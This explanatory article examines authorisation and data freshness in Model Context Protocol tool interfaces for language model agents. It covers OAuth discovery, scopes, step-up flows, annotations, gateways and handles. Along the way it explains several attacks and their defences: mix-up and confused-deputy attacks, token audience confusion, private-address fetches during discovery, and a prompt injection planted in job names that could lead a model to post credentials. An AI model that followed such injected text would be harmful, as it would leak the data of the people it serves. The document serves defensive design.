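# Authorisation and data freshness in tool interfaces for language model agents

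## How does a language model agent act on infrastructure through tools?

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot restart a server or delete a database record. A language model agent is a program that puts a model in a loop with tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The software runs the function and appends the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes either another tool call or a final answer.

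Some of these tools act on infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases and cloud accounts on which an organisation's other software depends. Suppose that an operations team runs a cluster, a group of machines that share a queue of jobs. Each machine is a node, and a scheduler assigns jobs to nodes. The team pays for every node whether or not it is busy, so it asks an agent to remove the idle ones. Events then run as follows:

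- 14:00:00. The monitoring system samples node-17 and records no running jobs.
- 14:00:40. The agent requests the status of node-17 and receives that sample.
- 14:01:10. The scheduler starts a job on node-17.
- 14:01:15. The agent removes node-17, and the job dies with it.

No component malfunctioned. The sample was correct when the monitoring system took it and still correct when the agent received it. By the time the agent removed the node, however, the reading was 75 seconds old and had been false for the last five seconds. The loss also raises the question of whether the agent was allowed to remove that node, which depends on the team's rules and the agent's credentials.

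### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI application find and call tools, and read data, offered by a separate program. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it on 25 November 2024, citing the need for a custom connection to every new data source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. The fund's board controls budgets and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say, and the Model Context Protocol governance rules give seats to individuals, not companies.

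The latest revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) has since announced a schedule of two releases a year, so field names and rules may change again within months. The release post for the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month, but download counts are weak evidence of who uses the protocol or for what. In the same post, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries there. That is a vendor's own number in a launch announcement, but it is more telling than the download count because it concerns the kind of reading that the agent took of node-17.

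### The path of one tool call

MCP divides the work between a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. It creates one client inside itself for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with that server. The server is the program that offers tools and data, not a machine such as node-17. It may run on the user's own computer or on a provider's platform.

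Before calling any tool, the client asks the server for its list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, each entry includes a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and passes the result to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol specification for tools, a server may limit its list to the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so two callers may receive different lists.

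The model, with the list in front of it, writes that it wants to run `get_node_status` on node-17. The host intercepts this output, finds the client whose server offers the tool, and hands the call over. The client then sends a message in JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for writing function calls and their results as structured text:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
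  "params": {
    "name": "get_node_status",
    "arguments": { "node": "node-17" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match the eventual result to this request. The `_meta` block states which revision of the protocol the client uses and which optional features it supports. The server checks the arguments against the schema, checks that the caller may use the tool, and queries the monitoring system through that system's own interface, often with credentials that belong to the server and not to the user. MCP does not govern this last leg. The answer returns by the same route:

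```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"node\": \"node-17\", \"running_jobs\": 0}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "node": "node-17", "running_jobs": 0 },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the conversation. The result shows the model that node-17 has no running jobs, but not when this was observed. The message is valid without a time of observation, and the tool's developer did not add one.

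Even a tool author who adds the time of observation cannot be sure that it will reach the model. The result above contains the same output twice, as text and as structured data, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of August states that a server developer cannot know which form a given client will show to the model. If the time is only in the structured copy, a client that forwards only the text will drop it.

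The removal is a second call in the same format, with the name `remove_node` and the argument `node-17`. Nothing in it refers to the first call. MCP has been stateless since the July revision, so each request contains everything the server needs to process it, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* forbids servers to infer context from earlier requests on the same connection. To link two calls, a tool author must have the first return an identifier and the second accept it as an argument. The server also does not receive the full conversation, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps with the host by design. The server can therefore query the cluster but has no record of why the node is being removed. The host has the reason, a reading of zero jobs, but no direct view of the cluster. Unless a tool author links the two calls, only the model connects the reading to the removal.

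A call can stop at several points along the path. The host can show it to a person and wait for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends ("SHOULD") that a human always be able to deny a call, and it requires ("MUST") access controls on the server. The server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. In the July release post, Inian Parameshwaran of the database provider Supabase gave the example of confirming a query that would delete data. But either kind of approval takes time. If an operator spends a minute considering whether to remove node-17, the reading that justified the request is a minute older when the removal runs.

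When a tool fails, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the text, so the model can correct its arguments or change its plan. A tool can refuse a request in the same way. For example, if a removal tool found a job on node-17, it could return an error with that reason, and the agent could move on to another node.

### Authentication, authorisation and freshness

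Authentication establishes who is making a request. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request may include a client name and version, but the sender fills in these fields and the protocol does not verify them, so any program can call itself `ops-agent`. The MCP specification therefore advises against using them for security decisions. Evidence of identity has to come from a credential. For a remote server, this is normally an access token, which the client obtains through OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, and sends with each request. A local server that exchanges messages with its client through standard input and output should instead take credentials from its environment, meaning the settings under which the process runs.

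With agents, it can be unclear whose identity the credential should establish. The Model Context Protocol roadmap says that MCP authorisation is built around a person who approves access in a browser, but that more and more callers are agents with their own identities, acting for users who are not present. If the cluster clean-up runs overnight, the request to remove node-17 might arrive under the name of the agent, a service account that several agents share, or the engineer who set up the job.

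Authorisation is deciding whether a party may do what it requests. A server can be certain that a request to remove a node comes from the operations team's agent and still refuse it, because the team gave that agent permission only to read the state of nodes. Having an identifier does not give a caller permission either. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance on handles, which are identifiers that one call returns for use in later ones, a handle is only a name, and servers should check the caller's authorisation against it on every call. The same applies to the string `node-17`, which anyone who has seen a status page could type.

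Freshness is how closely data matches the present state of what it describes, and it does not depend on who requests the data. A request made with the most senior engineer's valid token would have returned the same sample from 14:00:00. MCP lets servers attach a time to live to certain results as a hint about how long a client may reuse them, but this does not measure the cluster's current state. Age alone does not determine whether data is wrong. A reading of node-17 from the previous day would have been accurate if no job had arrived since, while one taken at 14:01:09, six seconds before the removal, would have been as misleading as the one the agent used.

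A permitted action can therefore be wrong because the data behind it is old, and an action based on accurate data may still not be permitted. Suppose node-17 really had been idle, but the database team had reserved it as a spare in case another machine failed. The reading of zero jobs would have been accurate and current, but the agent would still not have been permitted to remove the node.

Authorisation can also depend on data freshness. The team authorised the agent to remove only idle nodes, so whether the removal at 14:01:15 was permitted depends on whether node-17 was idle at that moment. A sample taken at 14:00:00 cannot establish this. An access system that checks only whether the agent has permission to remove nodes will approve the call whether or not the node is idle.

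### Narrow tools and general command tools

How much of that condition a team can enforce depends partly on the kind of tool that it gives the agent. A narrow tool performs one defined operation on constrained arguments. A general command tool runs whatever command or code the model writes. Either can remove the node:

```python
remove_node(node="node-17")                         # narrow tool
run_command(command="kubectl delete node node-17")  # general command tool
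```

`kubectl` is the command-line program for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows both designs. *Tools*, the July text of the MCP tools specification, includes one example of a weather tool that takes a location and another of a tool called `execute_sql` that takes a region and any database query.

An input schema can restrict the narrow tool much more tightly than the general one. It can limit `node` to the names of machines in one cluster, so that the server can reject any other value. If the schema for `run_command` leaves the command open, it can require only that the argument be a string, and a command to delete every node in the cluster is as valid as the one above. The difference also affects anything that screens traffic on its way to the server. Over HTTP, each tool call must now carry the tool's name in a header, which the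 Model Context Protocol release post presents as a way for gateways to authorise calls without parsing the message body. A gateway can use this header to block `remove_node` for some callers, but it can't use it to distinguish listing nodes from deleting them through the general tool, because the header contains `run_command` in both cases.

The drawback of narrow tools is that an agent needs many of them. With a hundred tools on a server, the model is given a hundred descriptions before the user has asked anything, and according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, tool selection tends to get worse as the list grows. A single tool that runs commands can replace most of those tools.

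Neither line of code above protects the job on node-17, because neither includes the age of the reading or checks the node again. A developer can write `remove_node` to query the scheduler immediately before removing the node and return an error if a job is running, so that every call includes the check. With `run_command`, the model can write an equivalent check into the command itself, or add checks that no tool developer thought to provide, but the job is then protected only if the model does so each time.

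## What authorisation does the Model Context Protocol provide?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how a client obtains an access token and how a server checks it. A team can use these rules to let its agent read the state of every node but not remove any. The rules offer no way to let the agent remove node-17 only while node-17 is idle, because a permission in MCP is a name attached to a token, with no conditions about nodes.

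Authorisation is also optional. Under the Model Context Protocol specification an implementation may do without it, and one that supports it follows different rules depending on how client and server exchange messages:

- Over HTTP, it SHOULD follow the OAuth flow set out below.
- Over standard input and output (stdio), the usual channel to a local server, it SHOULD NOT follow that flow and should take credentials from its environment.
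- Over any other channel, it MUST follow established security practice for that channel.

"SHOULD" permits exceptions for good reasons, so a remote server that checks its own API keys can still conform. MCP's tools specification requires access controls but does not prescribe OAuth.

A local server may have no token limiting what it does. If an administrator of the cluster starts one on her laptop, it can use any administrator credentials in its environment. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. It recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a process can reach, and it requires clients with one-click installation to show the exact command before running it. A sandbox protects the laptop better than it protects the cluster, because a server that manages the cluster's nodes must be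 able to reach them.

### From the first request to the token

MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that separates the server that issues tokens from the server that accepts them. The MCP server is a resource server, which holds protected resources and accepts tokens for access to them. The MCP client is an OAuth client, which requests access on the user's behalf. An authorisation server asks the user for approval and issues the tokens. One organisation may run both servers, and MCP does not specify how the authorisation server works internally.

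Suppose that the cluster's MCP server is at `cluster.example.com`, its authorisation server is at `auth.example.com`, and an engineer's agent has never connected to either. The client sends its first request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401, which means that the request lacks valid credentials, and adds a header in the form that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* illustrates:

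```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://cluster.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="nodes:read"
```

The header gives the permission that the request needs and the address of the protected resource metadata, a short document about how to obtain access:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://cluster.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
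  "scopes_supported": ["nodes:read"]
}
```

A server may omit the address from the header if it publishes the document at a standard location. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires clients to support both methods. Either way, the client learns from the cluster server which authorisation server to use, so the client's developer does not have to configure one in advance and the model does not have to supply one.

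The client then fetches a second document from `auth.example.com`. It lists the addresses for approval and for tokens, the features that the authorisation server supports, and the server's identifier, called the issuer. The client must reject the document unless the issuer matches the address it used to build the request. Without this check, an attacker could publish a document at `attacker.example` that gave `auth.example.com` as the issuer, and later issuer checks would use a false value.

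Discovery creates a risk because the client fetches addresses that an unfamiliar server supplies. *Security Best Practices* describes a malicious server that sends the client to 169.254.169.254, an internal address where large cloud platforms provide credentials to their machines. A client running on such a machine would request the credentials and might leak them in a later error message. The guidance therefore recommends that clients require HTTPS and block private addresses. Checking an address beforehand is not enough, because a domain name can point to a safe machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later.

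#### Registration

To ask for a token, the client needs a client ID that identifies it to the authorisation server. In a company's own software, an administrator usually registers each application in advance. But an MCP client may have to connect to a server its developers have never heard of, and the protocol recommends a Client ID Metadata Document for this case. The client's developer publishes a small file containing the client's name and permitted return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client ID. The authorisation server fetches the file and checks that it lists the return address in the request. This prevents an attacker from combining a well-known client's ID with a return address on the attacker's own website.

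The check is weaker for a client on the engineer's laptop, because the client's return address is normally `localhost`, the laptop itself. Another program on the laptop can present the genuine client's ID, listen on a local port and wait for the engineer to approve what looks like the genuine client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorisation server to display the host name of the return address and recommends an extra warning for `localhost`. Both measures rely on the engineer noticing something odd, but the genuine client's approval screen would show the same host name. Ayesha Dissanayaka, an architect at the identity software company WSO2, writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) that the client's document identifies a client but does not authenticate a specific instance of an agent.

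Clients can register in two other ways. A client that already has an ID arranged by an administrator should use that first. If neither such an ID nor a metadata document is available, the client can use Dynamic Client Registration, in which it posts its details to the authorisation server and receives a new ID. The July revision deprecated this method, and Model Context Protocol (2026) schedules its removal for the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Dissanayaka objects that this method requires the authorisation server to store a record for every short-lived client that connects.

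Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires a client to store the credentials it receives from an authorisation server under that server's issuer identifier, and never to present them to another authorisation server. If the cluster server switches to a new authorisation server, the client has to register again. Client IDs based on metadata documents are exempt because any authorisation server can fetch the same document.

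#### The approval and the code

The client opens the engineer's browser at an address on the authorisation server with these parameters, shown here without web encoding:

```
response_type         = code
client_id             = https://agent.example.org/oauth/client.json
redirect_uri          = http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
scope                 = nodes:read
code_challenge        = <SHA-256 hash of a random secret>
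code_challenge_method = S256
resource              = https://cluster.example.com/mcp
```

The engineer logs in and approves. The authorisation server then sends her browser back to the client with an authorisation code, which the client exchanges for a token by a direct request. An attacker may be able to intercept the code as it passes through the browser. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes an intercepted code useless on its own. The client generates a random secret *v*, called the verifier, and sends only its hash SHA-256(*v*) at the start. It reveals *v* when it redeems the code, and the authorisation server checks that *v* matches the earlier hash. A thief with the code and the hash cannot feasibly compute *v*. MCP clients must refuse to continue if the authorisation server's metadata does not list support for PKCE.

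The `resource` parameter identifies the server the token is for. The client must include it both when it requests approval and when it redeems the code, even if the authorisation server does not support it. An authorisation server that supports the parameter binds the token to `cluster.example.com` as its audience.

PKCE does not stop a mix-up attack, in which an attacker controls one of the authorisation servers the client uses. The engineer connects to another MCP server, whose authorisation server belongs to the attacker. The attacker's server redirects her browser to `auth.example.com`, where she sees a genuine approval page and accepts. The genuine code comes back to the client, which sends both the code and the verifier to the attacker's server because it still has that server on record for this login.

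Issuer validation prevents this attack. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer of its chosen authorisation server. The response can include an `iss` value that identifies the server that produced the code, and the client must compare this value with the recorded issuer as exact strings before it sends the code anywhere. Here, the response would contain `https://auth.example.com` while the client had recorded the attacker's address, so the client would stop.

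However, the specification says only that authorisation servers SHOULD include `iss`. If the server's metadata advertises `iss` but the response lacks it, the client must reject the response. If the metadata does not advertise it and the response lacks it, the client proceeds. *Security Best Practices* acknowledges that the check gives no protection where an honest authorisation server omits the value. According to the specification, a future revision is expected to make `iss` mandatory.

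### Checking the token and keeping it in one place

The client includes the new token in a header on every request to the cluster server. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server, and must respond to an invalid or expired token with another 401. The authorisation server should issue tokens with short lifetimes so that a stolen one soon stops working.

The audience check matters because several servers may trust the same authorisation server. Suppose the engineer also connects her agent to a calendar server that an attacker has taken over. The calendar server receives a genuine token with each request and could forward it to the cluster server. If the cluster server checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept the token and act for the attacker. If it also checks the audience, it will find the calendar server's address and refuse the token.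 Dissanayaka calls audience confusion the most common exploit in production, but gives no figures.

The cluster server must not forward the engineer's token to other systems either. To read the monitoring system, it needs a separate credential that is valid there. If it forwarded the engineer's token, the monitoring system's logs might record the engineer as the source of requests that the cluster server had made. Forwarding could also let callers bypass limits that depend on knowing which client sent a request. And if the server forwarded tokens without checking them, anyone with a stolen token could extract data through it.

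This ban makes authorisation harder in the systems behind an MCP server. If the cluster server reaches the scheduler through one powerful service account, every request arrives under the same name, and the scheduler cannot distinguish an administrator from an intern. Only the MCP server's own checks can then stop the intern from removing a node. A server can avoid this by obtaining a separate token for each user from the scheduler's authorisation server, if the scheduler has one.

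#### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen to an MCP server that acts as a proxy, passing requests to some other company's API. Suppose the proxy gives agents access to a cloud provider. It has a single client ID with the provider, whichever MCP client is calling, and it lets new MCP clients register themselves. The attack then runs as follows:

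1. The engineer connects her own client through the proxy. The cloud provider asks for her approval, and when she gives it, stores a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, giving a return address on the attacker's website.
3. The attacker sends the engineer a link that starts a login for this new client, and she clicks on it.
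4. The provider finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's client ID and skips the approval page.
5. The provider sends a code to the proxy, which issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and acts on the cloud account as the engineer.

PKCE does not stop this attack, because the attacker's client began the login and holds the verifier. Checking the return address against the registered one does not stop it either, since the attacker registered that address. The attack works because the engineer approved the proxy once and the provider applied her approval to every client behind it.

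As a remedy, the proxy must show its own approval page before it sends anyone to the provider. The page must name the MCP client, list the permissions requested and show the return address. The proxy must store each approval under the client's ID. In step 3 the engineer would then see a request from a client she had never used, and could decline it.

### Scopes and step-up authorisation

A scope is a named permission attached to a token, and in MCP each server's developer decides which scopes exist and what they cover. WunderGraph, a company that sells software for connecting APIs, built a scheme in which an agent needs `mcp:connect` to connect, `mcp:tools:read` to list the tools, and both `mcp:tools:call` and a tool-specific scope to run a tool. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a read operation that requires `employees:read` and a write operation that requires `employees:write`.

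When a token is valid but lacks a scope, the server should answer with status 403 and state what is missing:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="nodes:remove",
  resource_metadata="https://cluster.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The client can then start step-up authorisation, in which it returns to the authorisation server, asks for a token with more scopes and repeats the original request. It should ask for the union of the scopes that it has requested before and those in the new challenge. If *R* is the set requested so far and *C* is the set in the challenge, the next request is for *R* ∪ *C*. Three calls to the cluster server show the effect:

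| Tool call | Scope in the server's challenge | Scopes that the client then requests |
|---|---|---|
| `get_node_status` | `nodes:read` | `nodes:read` |
| `remove_node` | `nodes:remove` | `nodes:read`, `nodes:remove` |
| `cancel_job` | `jobs:cancel` | `nodes:read`, `nodes:remove`, `jobs:cancel` |

If the engineer approves each time, the agent ends up with all three permissions and keeps them when it goes back to reading status, because the step-up flow has no mechanism for dropping a scope. An agent that works through enough varied tasks will eventually hold most of the scopes the server offers.

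This only partly satisfies least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current work requires. The flow follows the principle at the start. An agent that only reads never receives `nodes:remove`, and each extension requires a new request that the authorisation server can log and the engineer can refuse. But the union gradually produces a broad token, and *Security Best Practices* warns that anyone who steals a broad token gains access to unrelated tools.

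If the client instead replaces its old scopes with the new ones, it can get stuck in a loop of approval requests, as Soormally found with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript development kit. The client held `employees:read` and tried to write. It received a challenge for `employees:write`, requested only that scope, and lost the ability to read. When it next tried to read, it received a challenge for `employees:read` and lost the ability to write, so the browser kept opening for approval. Under the specification at the time, servers were expected to include the caller's existing scopes in each challenge, which would have prevented the loop but required servers to keep track of what each client already had. Soormally proposed that the server list only the scopes the operation needs and that the client add them to those it already has. The July revision works this way.

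For an agent on infrastructure, the union is the better default. The loop would hinder the very agent that reads a node's status before each removal, because it constantly alternates between two scopes. A team that wants narrower tokens can still have its client discard the token after each clean-up and start again from the first 401, but the next removal will then need another approval.

The specification is less precise about refusals. Under the step-up instructions, a client includes scopes that it previously *requested*, but another passage refers to scopes previously *granted*. If the engineer refuses `nodes:remove` and later agrees to `jobs:cancel`, a client that follows the step-up instructions literally will request `nodes:remove` again alongside it. An authorisation server may issue fewer scopes than the client requests, so it can withhold `nodes:remove`. If it does not, the engineer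 has to notice that scope a second time.

If the server's first challenge names no scope, the client should request every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list. *Security Best Practices* justifies this by arguing that a general-purpose client cannot judge individual scopes, so the user and the authorisation server should choose among them at the approval page. This is reasonable only if the server's developer has kept the list short. The same guidance lists publishing every possible scope in `scopes_supported` as a common mistake, and notes that users abandon approval pages that list too many scopes.

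Like any other approval, a step-up takes time, and the agent's reading of the node gets older while it waits. If nobody is there to approve, as in an overnight clean-up, the client may hold its own credentials. A client with its own credentials may attempt the step-up or abort at once.

Scopes can also affect which tools a server lists for a caller. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that lists no longer vary between connections, but they can still depend on the token, which arrives with every request. If the list omits `remove_node`, a model is unlikely to call it, and without that call the server does not issue the challenge that would start a step-up. A developer who wants permissions to grow on demand therefore has to list tools that the caller cannot yet run. Hiding a tool does not protect it, since a client can send any tool name, so the server has to check the token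 when the call arrives.

### What a scope cannot express

MCP treats an OAuth scope such as `nodes:remove` only as a string. Scopes can separate reading from removing, but MCP has no language for expressing a rule such as "an agent may remove at most five nodes a night, only from the batch pool, and only when they are idle." Teams must write rules about particular actions or arguments elsewhere.

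A server can approximate some of these rules, because the specification lets it determine the required scopes from the arguments and context of a request. The cluster server might accept `nodes:remove` for ordinary machines and require `nodes:remove-reserved` for the database team's spare. The rule that determines which scope node-17 requires would still be in the server's code. A 403 response would be the client's only indication of the rule, and an administrator looking at the token would see two scope names with no explanation of when each applies.

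Idleness is harder because it can change after the authorisation server issues the token. The MCP server's code therefore has to check it when the call arrives. *Security Best Practices* lists it as a mistake to rely on a token's scopes without further checks on the server.

Approval can also become outdated. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth captures the user's consent once, when the authorisation server grants access, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. A valid token for removing nodes is therefore weak evidence that the engineer wanted node-17 removed. Dissanayaka assigns the question of whether the user wanted a particular action to the agent's own software, and MCP leaves decisions about individual calls to the host and the server.

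### How the rules developed

The first release of the specification, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorisation framework. Four revisions over the following two years built the present one:

- **26 March 2025.** The first framework based on OAuth 2.1 appeared, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records. MCP servers were responsible for authenticating users and issuing tokens.
- **18 June 2025.** The specification reclassified MCP servers as resource servers and moved those duties to a separate authorisation server, a change that Parecki (2025), an identity specialist at Okta, summarised on the day. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), clients now also had to use the `resource` parameter, so that malicious servers could not obtain usable tokens for other services.
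- **25 November 2025.** Model Context Protocol lists Client ID Metadata Documents, a second format for discovering authorisation servers, and challenges that ask for further scopes during use. The 401 header became optional for servers that publish their metadata at the standard location.
- **28 July 2026.** Clients had to validate `iss` whenever it was present and to keep credentials separate for each issuer. The revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration and made the client responsible for accumulating scopes.

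The June 2025 revision made the largest structural change by letting companies use the authorisation servers they already ran for other software. Under the March rules, anyone offering a tool for reading node status also had to handle logins and issue tokens.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July revision and finds that none introduces a fundamentally new authorisation concept. That seems right, and it is mostly good news for server operators, because mix-up attacks and audience checks are familiar OAuth problems with known remedies. It also means that MCP has inherited OAuth's assumptions. The July revision adds guidance on refresh tokens, which let a client renew its access without another login, but a client must not assume that it will receive one. An agent that runs overnight may therefore find that its token has expired and that it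 cannot get a new one until someone is awake to approve the request.

### Enterprise-managed authorisation

The standard flow leaves each employee to decide which servers to connect. This causes difficulty for employers, whose identity provider is the system through which employees log in to all their work applications. *ID Token Authz Grant* (IETF, 2025), a draft standard from the body that maintains the OAuth standards, explains that the identity provider has no record of the connection when one application obtains access to another in the ordinary way. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) adds that employees have to approve every server individually and can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

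The enterprise-managed extension, which became stable on 18 June 2026, moves this decision to the identity provider. An administrator enables a server for particular groups or roles, and employees in those groups receive access when they log in. Documentation for a Go implementation on pkg.go.dev divides the process into three exchanges:

1. The employee logs in through the identity provider, and the client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
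2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and receives an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement for use with the MCP server's authorisation server.
3. The client presents the ID-JAG to that authorisation server and receives an ordinary access token.

The employee never sees an approval page for the individual server. This saves her a tedious step and gives the security team one record of who has access to what, but she also loses the chance to notice that her agent is asking for permission to remove nodes. The administrator's policy has to be correct because fewer people will see the requested permissions before the agent acts.

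The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the MCP server's authorisation server all support it. Clients never activate it by default, according to Model Context Protocol. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Carleton named Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase as servers. Most of these servers are for planning and design applications, but Supabase provides databases, which agents can damage as badly as they can damage a cluster.

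The extension would let the operations team control which engineers may connect an agent to the cluster server. It would not by itself cover a clean-up that runs under the agent's own identity, because the exchange begins with a person's login. The identity provider also takes no part in the tool calls that follow, so it cannot stop one that removes a node that has just started a job.

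## Who decides whether a particular tool call is allowed?

A valid token with the scope `nodes:remove` leaves open whether the agent may remove node-17 at 14:01:15. Four programs along the path of the call can make that decision, and each works from different facts:

| Place | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Client, inside the host | The conversation, the arguments, and the tools of every connected server | The server's code and the cluster's current state |
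| Gateway between client and server | The token, the tool's name, and any arguments copied into headers | The conversation, the cluster, and calls that take another route |
| MCP server | The token, all the arguments, its own records, and whatever it can query | The conversation and the agent's use of other servers |
| System behind the server | Its own state at the moment of the change | Often, which person or agent is behind the request |

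No row contains everything that the team's rule needs.

### The client: annotations and approval

A server may attach annotations to a tool, which are optional statements about how the tool behaves. MCP has had four behavioural hints since March 2025. The maintainers' post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, from Model Context Protocol (2026), pairs each hint with something that a client might do:

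| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible client behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy things as well as add them | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external parties | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

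If the developer of `remove_node` leaves out the annotations, a client should by default assume that the tool may destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside the cluster. However, many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

Most of the values are easy to choose for the cluster server. `get_node_status` only reads, and `remove_node` is destructive. `idempotentHint` is harder to set for `remove_node`, because removing node-17 a second time is harmless only if no new machine has taken that name. If the first call times out and someone attaches a new machine under the same name before the client retries, the retry removes the new machine.

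Annotations come from the server whose tools they describe, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to consider annotations untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The specification kept the annotations and left each client to decide how much weight to give them. The operations team can reasonably trust its own cluster server behind the company login. It has no such reason to trust a server that an engineer found online, but most clients treat every installed server as trusted.

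Even an accurate annotation gives little information about a particular call, because it is part of the tool's definition. `remove_node` has the same `destructiveHint` whether node-17 is idle or running fifty jobs. The developer of a general tool such as `run_command` has to annotate it for the worst command it could run, so a client that follows the hints will warn even before a command that only lists nodes.

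Annotations on one tool also cannot describe the risk of using several together. The maintainers' post discusses what the software developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Suppose that a status tool returns job names, which any user of the cluster can write, and that the agent can also read credentials and post to a public chat channel. An attacker could put an instruction in a job name, and the model might follow it and post the credentials, even if every tool's annotations were accurate. The client is best placed to detect this combination because it has access to every server's tools. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the client could require approval for any call that sends data out.

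The post recommends using annotations to improve prompts and as one input to a policy, and relying on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network rules, for safety guarantees. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, the maintainers regard it as a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

The client can also ask a person. The specification recommends that applications show a tool's inputs before the call and request confirmation for sensitive operations. A prompt that reads "remove_node, node-17" lets the engineer catch a wrong name, but she can't tell whether the node is idle unless the host also shows the reading and its age. The maintainers reported in March 2026 that no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, and that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and rely on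 sandboxes.

The Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations lists as an open question whether the protocol should have annotations that change between invocations, and it is discussing a draft proposal on preflight checks. Either feature could let a server warn the client about this particular removal, although the client would still depend on the server's honesty.

### The gateway: rules on mirrored arguments

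A gateway can already block `remove_node` by the tool name in the request's header. To let it decide by argument as well, the server's developer can add `x-mcp-header` to a parameter in the input schema:

```json
"properties": {
  "pool": { "type": "string", "x-mcp-header": "Pool" },
  "node": { "type": "string", "x-mcp-header": "Node" }
}
```

The client then copies the values into headers when it makes the call:

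```http
Mcp-Name: remove_node
Mcp-Param-Pool: batch
Mcp-Param-Node: node-17
```

The gateway can now allow the clean-up agent to remove nodes only from the batch pool, and it can do this without parsing the message body. It can also count removals, so it is a practical place to enforce a limit of five a night.

However, the model wrote these values, and the gateway has no other information about the cluster. If the model writes `batch` alongside the name of the database team's spare node, the request satisfies the rule. The server therefore has to check that the node belongs to the pool. It also has to act on the same values that the gateway checked. Otherwise, a caller could bypass the rule by putting one node in the header and another in the body.

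Mirroring has other limits. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, developers can mirror strings, integers and booleans into HTTP headers, but not lists or decimal numbers. They therefore cannot mirror the list of nodes for a tool that removes several in one call. Developers should not mirror passwords or personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers. If a mirroring annotation breaks the format rules, an HTTP client must drop the tool from its list, so a typo could make `remove_node` unavailable. Clients that communicate with local servers over standard input and output may ignore mirroring.

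A developer could also mirror the `command` argument of `run_command`, since it is a string. But the gateway would then have to work out what an arbitrary shell command does, which is much harder than comparing pool names.

### The server: handles and current state

The server receives every argument and can query the scheduler, so it can check the pool, the reservation and the running jobs together. But it has no record of how the agent arrived at the request.

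The cluster server could use an identifier, or handle, to tie a removal to a reading. A tool called `inspect_node` would return the number of running jobs and a handle such as `insp_7f3a`, and `remove_node` would require that handle. The server would then have a record of the node, the caller and the time of the reading behind each removal, and could refuse the removal if the reading was more than 30 seconds old.

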